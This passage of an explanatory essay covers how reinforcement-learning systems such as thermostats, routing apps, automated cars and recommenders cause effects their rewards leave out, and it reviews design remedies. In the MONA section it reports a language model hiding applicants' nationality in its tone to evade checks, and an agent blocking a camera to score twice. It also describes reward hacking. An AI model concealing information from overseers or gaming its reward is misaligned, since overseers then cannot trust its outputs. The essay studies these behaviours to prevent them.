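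A shared default schedule can synchronise heating across homes without any signal from the grid. In a 2022 paper in *Applied Energy*, Lee and Zhang analysed data that owners of ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. According to Industrial News, if hundreds of homes keep a default schedule that turns the heating up at 6 a.m., demand peaks at 6.05, about an hour before daylight in a New York winter, when solar panels produce nothing. Lee and Zhang blame a focus "purely on local energy efficient control". They found that such schedules increase peak demand by nearly 50%, according to IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*.

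That figure describes demand for heat, which adds load to the grid only where homes heat with electricity. Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not claiming the problem existed yet, because heat pumps were still relatively rare, but that it would become a challenge as more homes switched to them.

One remedy Zhang suggests is to stagger the morning start. For example, suppose 1,000 homes have heat pumps that each draw 5 kilowatts when running and normally run 40% of the time. Together they draw 2,000 kilowatts on an ordinary night. If the morning schedule makes them all run continuously for half an hour from six, they draw 5,000. If their starts are spread evenly over two hours, a quarter of them are in that half hour at any moment, and the total is 2,750. Each family still wakes up to a warm house, provided its heat pump starts early enough. Rewarding a thermostat only for temperature and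 fuel does not encourage this staggering.

More recent data show how people set their thermostat schedules, but not how those schedules affect the peak. Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied ecobee thermostats in 1,263 Californian households from 2017 to 2025 and found 517 different schedule names, only three of which were the manufacturer's defaults. They argue that models of flexible demand assume too much uniformity in behaviour. The variety of names makes it less likely that everyone follows the same default, but a family can call its schedule "School day" and still start the heating at six, and many families get up at about the same time whatever the default schedule is. California's winters are also mild, so the data are a poor guide to heating peaks in New York.

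### Data-centre cooling and the South Australian blackout

These thermostats can cause a peak without learning anything. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues cite the cooling of Google's data centres as an example of a learned controller in use, and call it one of the first major real-world applications of reinforcement learning. In the system Google described in 2018, two layers of checks compared the learned controller's actions with safety constraints set by human operators.

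Such constraints work much like projection in adaptive control. They keep the system within a range known to be safe, however wrong the learned model may be. They work best where engineers can list the dangers in advance. A cooling plant is a good candidate because most of what matters happens inside one building that one company owns. But the constraints cover only the dangers that the operators thought of. If a system saved electricity by evaporating more water, for example, a limit on server temperature would not protect the local water supply.

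Families can agree completely that the grid should supply cheap and reliable heat, and their thermostats can still produce a peak in demand at five past six. This is a reason to doubt Gilbert and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning could enter power grids without reshaping them as long as people agree on what the grid is for and whom it should serve.

The white paper gives the September 2016 blackout in South Australia as an example of what can go wrong. In its account, extreme weather and reduced output from wind farms cut the state's supply, and the system automatically tried to bring in power from neighbouring Victoria. This overloaded the Heywood interconnector between the two states. South Australia was cut off, and its grid failed completely. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the crisis mainly to participants who behaved differently from what the system's designers had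 assumed, under rules that were unclear about abnormal conditions.

No learning system was involved. When a region on an alternating-current grid loses generation, the physics of the network makes more power flow in over its remaining links, without any decision by software, until protective equipment disconnects them.

The blackout is therefore poor evidence about reinforcement learning. It fits unmodelled dynamics better than exogenous feedback, because it began with a storm and not with a change caused by an optimised policy. Unmodelled dynamics is the older problem of a system that works well under the conditions its designers had in mind and fails outside them. Gilbert and colleagues expect such failures to become more common as grid optimisation improves. That could happen if optimisation leaves less spare capacity or makes more devices react to the same signal. But better control could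 also help a grid recover, and a single blackout caused without either kind of learning cannot show which effect would be larger.

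## Road traffic: navigation apps and learned driving

Drivers help to cause traffic but treat it as given, much as a bill-minimising thermostat treats the electricity price. A standard example, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours if a share $x$ of the drivers use it, so it takes six minutes if a tenth of them use it and an hour if they all do.

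The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it and everybody needs an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, those drivers would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average trip takes

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$$

hours, which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$, where it comes to 45 minutes. Nobody would arrive later than before. The split would not last, though, because any driver on the wide road could save about half an hour by switching.

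The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains such failures as externalities. When half the drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver spends 30 minutes there and adds 30 minutes to the other drivers' combined travel time, but she considers only her own 30 minutes.

### What a routing app changes

Suppose that only people with a navigation app know about the narrow road, and that the app always sends them the faster way.

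| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 min | 60 min | 55 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 60 min | 45 min |
| 90% | 54 min | 60 min | 55 min |
| 100% | 60 min | – | 60 min |

The app helps drivers as a whole until half of them use it, after which further adoption undoes the gain. But at 90% adoption, users still arrive six minutes before other drivers, so comparing users with non-users would make the app look useful at every stage short of full adoption. Ordinary A/B tests of recommenders also miss this kind of collective effect.

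An app used by every driver could cut the average trip to 45 minutes by sending each driver along the wide road every other day. In the terms of performative prediction, this policy is optimal, while sending everyone down the narrow road is only stable. A rival app could then offer 30-minute trips every day by always recommending the narrow road, and it would attract customers until the advantage disappeared.

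Pigou's example leaves out the people who live along the shortcut. Suppose a jammed freeway takes 30 minutes, whether or not a few cars leave it. A residential street takes 20 minutes when quiet, and every 20 extra cars an hour add a minute. A hundred local drivers an hour also need the street. Of the 1,000 drivers an hour on the freeway, only those with an app know the shortcut.

| Freeway drivers with the app | Time each of them saves | Their combined saving | Local drivers' combined loss | Net effect |
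|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 min | 375 min | 250 min | +125 min |
| 10% | 5 min | 500 min | 500 min | 0 |
| 20% or more | 0 | 0 | 1,000 min | −1,000 min |

At 20% the street is as slow as the freeway, so the app stops diverting additional cars. By then its users gain nothing, and every local driver loses ten minutes. Residents also suffer noise and exhaust fumes. These harms are exogenous to an app that minimises its users' travel time.

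Out-of-date traffic data can make congestion worse. *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (2017) models drivers who recalculate the shortest route at every junction, using congestion data from the previous time step. If several drivers face the same choice and see the same data, they all switch to the same road, find it congested and switch again. The paper proves that they can circle for ever without arriving. It also finds that the worst-case ratio of their total travel time to that of the best coordinated routes grows at least in proportion to the number of junctions plus the number of drivers. A worst case over all possible road networks is weak evidence about a typical one, and an app could avoid the problem by splitting its users between routes.

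Gilbert and colleagues attribute congestion on local roads in Los Gatos, California, directly to drivers and indirectly to routing algorithms, whose shortcut worked for a few cars but not for many. They cite a 2018 newspaper article in which the town's director of parks and public works said the apps were "not able to respond fast enough to the overload they have created".

If the residential street above is typical, a faster response would solve only part of the problem. An app with perfect, instant data would stop the street from becoming slower than the freeway, but it would still send drivers there until the two were equally slow. The director's remark is one official's judgement. To measure how much of the traffic the apps caused, researchers would need car counts from before and after drivers adopted the apps, or from similar towns without a tempting shortcut.

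### What Project Flow's reward counts

Reinforcement learning can control how a car drives as well as where it goes. Much of the research on traffic concerns stop-and-go waves, also called phantom jams. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and cars further back come to a halt even though nothing is blocking the road. An automated car can weaken the wave by leaving a larger gap, which lets it slow down gently.

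*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports three experiments in which one automated car, run by hand-designed controllers, drove among human drivers on a closed circular track. The automated car reduced the variation in speed by between 50% and 81%. The number of cars passing per hour rose by 14% and 10% in two experiments and fell by 2.5% in the other. The track had no entrances or exits, so drivers could not respond by changing their route, and no new ones could join.

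Project Flow, from the University of California, Berkeley, is software that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement learning. According to Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, its developers trained a controller that reproduced the circular-track result, and then extended the method to freeways and city streets. Gilbert and colleagues give the reward for a freeway version as

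$$r=v_{\text{des}}-|v_{\text{des}}-v|-\alpha\sum_i\max(h_{\max}-h_i,\,0)$$

where $v$ is the average speed of all the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the car ahead. Gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, incur a penalty with weight $\alpha=0.1$. If traffic moves at 15 metres per second and five automated cars each follow at 0.6 seconds, the reward is $25-10-0.2=14.8$.

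This reward already includes everyone on the controlled stretch of road, including human drivers, but the stretch is only 800 metres long. With a discount factor of 0.999 and five steps a second, a reward ten minutes away has about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. The reward leaves out jams beyond the exit and a driver's decision to take another road tomorrow.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical deployment at a freeway exit between Oakland and Berkeley. They suggest that reinforcement learning might help with the side-street traffic that apps induce, but in their example the reward has no term for side streets, and the controller makes that traffic worse. It slows diesel vehicles near the exit, so their drivers start using residential streets near Emeryville, where people complain about noise and fumes. The records for the exit show less diesel congestion,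 which looks like an improvement if you don't know where the vehicles went.

They also say that buses, motorcycles, cyclists and homeless pedestrians might get worse access to the road because their movements are harder to predict. All of this is a thought experiment. It is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it is not evidence that such a controller would divert traffic.

### The Interstate 24 test

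In the largest real test, researchers put about 100 partially automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, from 14 to 18 November 2022. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe how they developed the learned controller, and their early versions show what changes when a reward accounts for other people.

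| What the reward counted | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| The automated car's own fuel use and its acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid penalties and left large gaps |
| The same, with a penalty for gaps that were too short or too long | Crashes continued, and most versions used more fuel. Where the automated car saved fuel, traffic as a whole did not |
| Fuel used by the car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it, over a longer horizon | No crashes. Fuel economy rose by 27% for the automated car and 20% for all cars |

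The fuel used by the cars behind was exogenous in the early versions, and the researchers later added it to the specification. The automated car also did better. We cannot tell how much of the improvement came from counting the other cars' fuel, because the last version in the table also had a longer horizon and received the recent speeds of the car ahead.

The deployed controller kept a reward of this kind but acted less directly, by choosing the speed and gap settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front at a set distance. A central computer, the Speed Planner, sent target speeds based on reports from the test cars and on commercial traffic data, which Lee and colleagues estimate was delayed by about three minutes. One neural network controlled the car below 60 miles per hour and another above it, because the low-speed network cut average speeds by more than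 a quarter in free-flowing traffic.

The next table compares simulated traffic in which 4% of the cars used the deployed controller with traffic in which none did. The ranges cover two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel economy without (mpg) | Fuel economy with (mpg) | Cars per hour | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | +2% to +3% | −2% |
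| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | +2% | No clear change |

The controller saved the most fuel in the situation its designers had in mind, but it slowed traffic slightly. In another simulation of congestion recorded on Interstate 24, fuel economy rose by 9.1%.

The results from the road are much less certain. Along 4.2 miles of the freeway, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, but nobody could observe the same mornings without the automated cars. Comparing days did not solve this, because traffic varies a good deal from day to day and the one day without automated cars, a Tuesday, also had bad weather.

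Jang and colleagues therefore compared vehicles by their distance from the nearest automated car ahead. Speeds varied less close behind an automated car, and vehicles there used less fuel per second. On the Friday, a combined measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 metres of an automated car, 29% lower than the 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. The researchers call these results preliminary and say further analysis might change their conclusions.

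The fuel figures need care because vehicles close behind an automated car also drove more slowly, and a slower vehicle can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a vehicle close behind that burned 1.9 grams a second at 18 metres per second would use about 106 grams per kilometre, while one farther back that burned 2 grams a second at 20 metres per second would use 100. Vehicles far from any automated car may also have been in different lanes or driven at different times of the morning, which could distort a comparison by distance. Randomly switching the controllers on and off for short periods would give a fairer comparison.

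The smoothing may not depend on learning either. In the same week, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single car with a hand-designed controller, in one of four lanes, reduced the oscillations in speed around it. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that such cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make everyone's journey steadier and save fuel. The evidence so far fits this claim, but it is stronger for steadier journeys than for fuel savings.

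### How drivers may adapt

An automated car absorbs traffic waves by leaving a gap, which also makes room for other drivers to cut in. The shortest of the three cruise-control settings, 1.2 seconds, leaves 30 metres at a speed of 25 metres per second, and the longest, 2 seconds, leaves 50 metres. A driver who cuts in gains a few metres, but the automated car then has to slow down to reopen the gap. The cars behind it slow down too, which could start a new wave.

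Jang and colleagues trained their controllers in a single-lane simulator, where nobody can cut in. They later added a data-based model of lane changes to check that the controllers could cope. If people learn over several months that certain cars always leave room, they may cut in more often, and a model based on their old habits would not predict the change. Five days with about 100 of these cars on the road was probably not enough for other drivers to learn that they leave room, as most would rarely have met one and had no reason to recognise it.

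Drivers may also change their routes, which sometimes benefits people outside the system. If smoother driving cut the freeway trip in the earlier example from 30 minutes to 28, the app would divert cars only until the residential street also took 28 minutes. It would divert 160 cars an hour instead of 200, and local drivers would lose 800 minutes instead of 1,000. If automated cars made the freeway slower, as in the simulated stop-and-go wave, more drivers would leave it.

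A faster or more pleasant road may also attract trips that people would not otherwise have made. If smoothing cuts the fuel each car uses per kilometre by 10%, but traffic then grows by more than about 11%, total fuel use rises. The extra drivers presumably benefit, since they choose to make the trips, but people living next to the road get more noise and exhaust fumes. Traffic growth could take years, as people change jobs or move house because of easier commutes. The simulations fix the number of cars in advance, and a one-week test is too short, so neither can measure this growth. Researchers would have to follow whole road networks for years and compare them with similar networks that had no automated cars.

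### One policy in many cars

Cars that run the same software, or depend on the same computer, can all fail at once, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. On the Thursday of the Interstate 24 test, a database query slowed the Speed Planner's server until it responded late or not at all, while more than 80 test cars were on the road. The day before, the server had been offline for about ten minutes. The cars had human drivers and their own cruise control to fall back on, and Jang and colleagues do not report any effect on traffic.

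A driverless taxi has no driver to take over when its software cannot decide what to do. Suppose that 100 of these taxis reach junctions where the traffic lights have lost power, and that each has a 1% chance of stopping for this reason. If the failures are independent, one taxi stops on average, and the chance that five or more stop is about 0.3%. If all the taxis run the same policy, and any condition that confuses one confuses them all, there is a 99% chance that none stops and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

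The average is one stopped taxi in both cases, so a failure rate per car does not distinguish between them. Other road users can drive around one stopped taxi, but perhaps not around 100. A company that trains and evaluates each car on its own trips leaves the effect of many cars stopping at once out of the optimisation, just as a video platform leaves out effects between users when it treats every user as a separate episode.

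## Design remedies: longer horizons, shorter horizons and penalties

Designers who know about an outside effect can try to include it in the optimisation or remove the reward for exploiting it. The simplest way to include a delayed effect is to lengthen the planning horizon. But a longer horizon also lets the system gain reward from slow changes in people that a system with a shorter horizon would have no incentive to cause.

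### The horizon dilemma

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the problem with an untested example of a self-driving car. If its horizon is too short, the car brakes hard just before stop signs. If its horizon is too long, the car may drive "well below the speed limit" to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, which could enrage other drivers and cause accidents. A longer horizon makes the car account for brake wear, provided that the reward counts it, but also favours slow driving, to the detriment of people whom the reward leaves out.

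A video app has a similar problem if its ranking slowly changes what creators make. Suppose the reward is each viewer's average daily watch time, and the app can change its ranking for one month in either of two ways. Favouring sensational videos raises watch time by one minute that month. Creators then make more of them and viewers gradually lose interest, which lowers watch time by 0.1 minutes in every later month. Favouring serials that stop at a cliffhanger annoys viewers and lowers watch time by one minute that month. But creators adopt the format, and viewers develop a habit they would rather not have, which raises watch time by 0.2 minutes in every later month.

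Over a horizon of $H$ months, including the current one, the sensational ranking is worth $1-0.1(H-1)$ and the cliffhanger ranking $-1+0.2(H-1)$.

| Horizon | Sensational ranking | Cliffhanger ranking | What the app gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +1.0 | −1.0 | Sensational videos |
| 8 months | +0.3 | +0.4 | Both |
| 24 months | −1.3 | +3.6 | Cliffhangers |

Sensational videos yield a net gain in reward at any horizon under 11 months and cliffhangers at any horizon over six, so no horizon rules out both. If cliffhangers instead took 15 months to yield one, a horizon of 12 to 14 months would avoid both. To find such a range, the company would have to know how quickly creators and viewers respond.

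A longer horizon also requires more data about other people. To plan around creators' reactions, the app might collect data on how much they earn and how much they depend on that income. Gilbert and colleagues warn of an "inappropriate flow" of information between people in different roles. A platform that knows which creators need its money to pay rent could offer them worse terms.

### Predicting long-term value

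Instead of waiting months for an outcome, a company can add a prediction of it to the reward:

$$r_t+w\,\hat y_t$$

Here $\hat y_t$ might be the estimated chance that a viewer will still use the app in six months, and $w$ is its weight. De Pasquale and colleagues say that researchers are exploring satisfaction and retention as objectives, but that sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult. If the outcome takes six months to observe, the company gets only two non-overlapping observations a year of how a catalogue change affects viewers.

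The usual way to learn such a prediction is to compare viewers. Like an ordinary A/B test, this misses effects that reach everyone through the catalogue, so the company would have to compare regions or periods with different catalogues.

Google corrected its ad ranking to account for ad blindness, which is the best evidence that this remedy can succeed. But Google measured only how users react, and the video app's developers also need to know how creators react. Retention is also a poor measure of whether the app is good for viewers, because it rises when cliffhangers get them into the habit of returning.

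### Short horizons with an overseer

A short horizon removes the reward for cliffhangers but leaves the damage from sensational videos uncounted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method in which the system optimises only its next action, while an overseer judges the later consequences. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\right]$$

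where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Rewards from later steps do not count towards earlier ones, so training gives the system no reason to prepare a long plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

In one test of MONA, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not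 depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

Another test used a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it records a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a cheating rate of 91.5%, and MONA with zero. Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between those of MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's estimates were inaccurate. Even with very inaccurate estimates, they found a horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

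MONA's protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application, the hidden signals returned. MONA cannot prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply from a chatbot. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer would not have recognised, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

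For the video app, an overseer who foresees two years of losses would deduct 2.3 minutes from the sensational ranking, giving it a score of −1.3. An overseer who forgets about creators would deduct nothing, and the app would use that ranking. The cliffhanger ranking scores −1 unless the overseer approves of the habit, as a manager whose bonus depends on watch time might.

An overseer may have to watch what happens after a ranking change to learn how creators respond. This is compatible with MONA if she learns it from past experiments. But if she keeps raising her approval of whatever increased watch time, the system could still learn to favour cliffhangers, though more slowly. Population-based training undid short-sightedness in a similar way in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

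Having humans approve every ranking would be too slow for a platform, so it would need a model to imitate the overseer. Heath tried this in the grid world with simple classifiers. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. That agent had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may not have been capable enough to cheat. Heath suggests content recommendation as a future test and expects the main difficulty to be obtaining an approval signal that captures real value to users.

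### Ignoring gains from a protected variable

A designer can also keep the long horizon and remove one route to reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call "delicate" variables, which are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate variable had developed the way it would after some default action. If $Z_a$ is the variable's path after action $a$, and $\bar a$ is the default, the score changes from

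$$U(a,Z_a)\quad\text{to}\quad U(a,Z_{\bar a})$$

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent treats the person as still standing there whatever it does, so pushing earns nothing and it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to the delicate variable, the person's position, but has no reason to change it.

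The designer has three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value. Experiments alone cannot identify the quantity that the method optimises, except for effects one step ahead, so the designer also needs a simulator or further causal assumptions.

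Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with users' interests as the delicate variable. With the remedy, interests drifted more slowly and accuracy hardly changed. Context swapping looked better at first but eventually led to more drift. No method stopped the drift, since even random recommendations changed people's interests in this simulation.

If the video app protects its catalogue in this way, the cliffhanger ranking scores −1 at every horizon, and the app has no reason to use it. But the sensational ranking scores +1 at every horizon, because the method removes later losses along with later gains. With an ordinary 24-month horizon, the app would not use the sensational ranking, but with the path-specific objective it would. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that unintended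 effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and the catalogue in this example does not meet that condition.

### Penalties for changing the world

A penalty on side effects can discourage both rankings, because it applies to changes whether or not they raise watch time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract $\beta\,d(s;s')$ from the reward, where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

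$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x}\max\left(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\right)$$

$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the system is already in state $x$, lower if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. Moving a vase to a shelf therefore incurs a small penalty, but breaking it incurs a large one because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. In one grid world, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish away, because eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, it can learn to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues eliminated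 both problems by comparing each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action.

A video app could fail in the same ways. If the baseline were its launch-day catalogue, the app would have an incentive to stop creators from changing topics of their own accord. If the baseline were a world without the app, it might promote a struggling channel, gain viewers, and then let the channel close.

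A penalty that compares each step with inaction depends on how inaction is defined. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the agent driving it does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling it. A video platform has to show videos in some order, so "doing nothing" could mean keeping last month's ranking. If that ranking already favours sensational videos, the platform can keep favouring them without penalty.

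Exact relative reachability is also impractical beyond grid worlds, because it requires a comparison of every pair of possible states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use a measure that is easier to estimate, called attainable utility preservation. It penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue $n$ other goals:

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

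Here $R(s,a)$ is now the ordinary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The researchers tested this method in SafeLife, a game described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), whose worlds have billions of possible states and contain green patterns that an agent can easily destroy. The ordinary reward does not depend on these patterns. The only extra goal was to maximise a number that a neural network calculated from each view of the game.

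| Task | Damage, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

So the penalty reduced damage that nobody had described to the agent, often with little loss of performance. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented damage at least as well in the three tasks without random cells. In the task with random cells, an agent with this cruder penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues also found that their own agent stopped moving if they raised $\lambda$ far enough.

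SafeLife agents observe the cells around them, including the green ones. If the video app's state contains only viewing histories, the estimates of $Q_i$ do not reflect a ranking's effect on creators, so the penalty does not cover it. Extra goals can protect a variable that is missing from the reward, but they give little protection if it is also missing from the observations. The penalty also applies to improvements, so an app with a complete record of its catalogue might avoid helping good new channels.

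### Counting other people's prospects

The reward can instead include the effects on others directly, as EcoAgent's did for creators. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a general version. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a possible description of how well others could do from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. Variants of the formula count only losses or only the worst case.

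The choice of variant can reverse the decision. Suppose that a month of sensational ranking improves the prospects of sensational creators by 3 and worsens those of documentary makers by 3. The two groups start with equal prospects and have equal probability, the app looks one month ahead, and $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\gamma$ are all 1. If the effects on creators are averaged, they cancel out and the ranking scores +1. If only losses count, it scores −0.5, and if only the worst case counts, it scores −2.

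Alamdari and colleagues demonstrated the method in grid worlds, where agents share tools and the only key to a factory. A video app never finishes its task, so it would need their other version, which adds other agents' expected rewards at every step. That version assumes the others follow fixed policies. Creators break this assumption when they change what they make in response to the ranking, and their response is the exogenous feedback the app was supposed to account for.

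### Limits that apply over time

A company may prefer to set a limit on harm instead of a price for it. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish fairness at every single recommendation from fairness over a longer period. They recommend putting the longer-term version into the objective as a soft constraint, which the system can break at a cost. A general form is

$$\sum_t r_t-\mu\,\max\left(0,\ \bar c-C\right)$$

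where $\bar c$ is the average of some harm over the period, $C$ is the limit and $\mu$ is the cost of exceeding it. This lets the app show many sensational videos during an election week if it shows fewer later. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a fix applied at a single point in time may fail because the feedback continues and can recreate the problem.

The app could limit sensational videos to 30% of new uploads, but creators take time to react to its ranking. Suppose each month of ranking that favours sensational videos raises their share by two percentage points three months later. If the app stops favouring them only when it measures 30%, the previous three months of ranking will still raise the share to 36%. To stay within the limit, the app has to stop at 24%, so the company needs to know the delay as well as the current share.

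### What the designer has to supply

The table compares the remedies in the video example.

| Remedy | Sensational ranking | Cliffhanger ranking | Information needed about creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizon | Unprofitable beyond 11 months | Profitable beyond 6 months | What they make, over many months |
| Long-term proxy | Discouraged if the proxy reflects the catalogue | Perhaps encouraged | How changes in the catalogue affect later viewing |
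| Short horizon with approval | Stopped if the overseer foresees the harm | Stopped unless the overseer likes it | A forecast of their response |
| Path-specific objective | Still profitable | Unprofitable | What they would make under a default ranking |
| Side-effect penalty | Discouraged | Discouraged | What they make, and how each ranking changes it |
| Reward for others' prospects | Depends on the variant | Depends on the variant | How each group would fare |
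| Limit on sensational uploads | Capped | Unaffected | The current share and the delay |

No remedy handles both rankings without information about creators, but a company may already know enough to rule out one of them. If cliffhangers are the main worry, a short horizon takes little effort and needs no model of creators. Combining remedies may also help, since an overseer could penalise sensational videos for their expected damage while a short horizon removes the reward for cliffhangers.

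Few of these remedies have been tested in realistic conditions. Google changed its ad ranking in a real product at large scale, and Kwai has run a long-horizon recommender on live users, though we can't tell from its revenue figures whether it avoided harm. The 2025 tests of MONA used language models only on two-step tasks, and Heath's 2026 follow-up used a four-by-four grid. The tests described above of path-specific objectives, relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and considerate rewards were all run in simulations, none of which included creators who adapt to a ranking.

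Simulations also make damage easier to measure. In SafeLife, researchers score an agent by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without it. A platform can't rerun last year with a different ranking to make the same comparison. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) says that even in simulated environments it is hard to define a measure of side effects that works across many settings.

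A penalty or limit on harm to the catalogue requires some measurement of the catalogue, and the optimisation did not account for the harm because nobody had made one. A rough measurement need not be expensive. If reviewers classify 400 randomly chosen uploads each month, they can estimate the share of sensational videos to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise of 12 points over a year. Comparing regions with different rankings would help show whether the app had caused the rise. But the reviewers would miss a rise in cliffhangers unless their categories included them.

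## Documentation, regulation and liability

A company has little commercial reason to count sensational videos if they don't lower its system's reward. The law could require the company to count them, to publish what it has decided not to count, or to pay for the damage. In the white paper that introduced exogenous feedback, Gilbert and colleagues argue mainly for documentation that courts and regulators can use, and they want much of the scrutiny to happen before a system is released.

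### Four design choices and their risks

The white paper lists four choices that every designer makes and links each to one main risk.

| Design choice | Risk | Main support in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Information reaches people who should not have it | An appeal to privacy theory |
| What the reward counts | Reward hacking (a high score without the intended result) | A maze example |
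| Which observations and actions to leave out | Regulatory capture (public bodies start to serve the firm) | Analogies with airlines, broadcasters and jaywalking |
| Whether to train several agents together | Goodhart's law (a measure fails once others adapt to it) | The "flash crash" of 2010 |

The link between rewards and reward hacking has the best support. An agent that earns points for being close to the exit of a maze may go around the maze instead of through it, and researchers have seen many such cases. Gilbert and colleagues suggest removing parts of the reward one at a time to see which the agent exploits. They admit that several versions of the reward may pass this test, and that choosing among them depends on what the designer thinks the activity is for.

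The white paper only partly argues for the link between horizons and information. A video app that plans around creators' reactions needs data about creators, but the paper doesn't work out which uses of that data would be wrong and leaves the fuller analysis to later work.

Regulatory capture can begin when a carmaker drops some sensors or signals to make learning easier, as Tesla did when it relied on cameras alone. If its cars then dominate the roads, cities may rebuild junctions and change rules to suit what the cars can detect. As evidence, the white paper quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of a self-driving company, who proposed asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that can cope with someone on a pogo stick. The remark shows that someone in the industry wanted the public to adapt, but not that any agency had complied. The later steps are conjecture,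 and cities might rebuild their roads even for cars with every possible sensor.

In the flash crash, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly erased about a trillion dollars in market value. This suggests that fast automated reactions can destabilise a market, but it isn't evidence that training agents together makes a crash more likely. Joint training might reduce that risk, because each agent learns to expect the others' responses, which would otherwise be exogenous to it.

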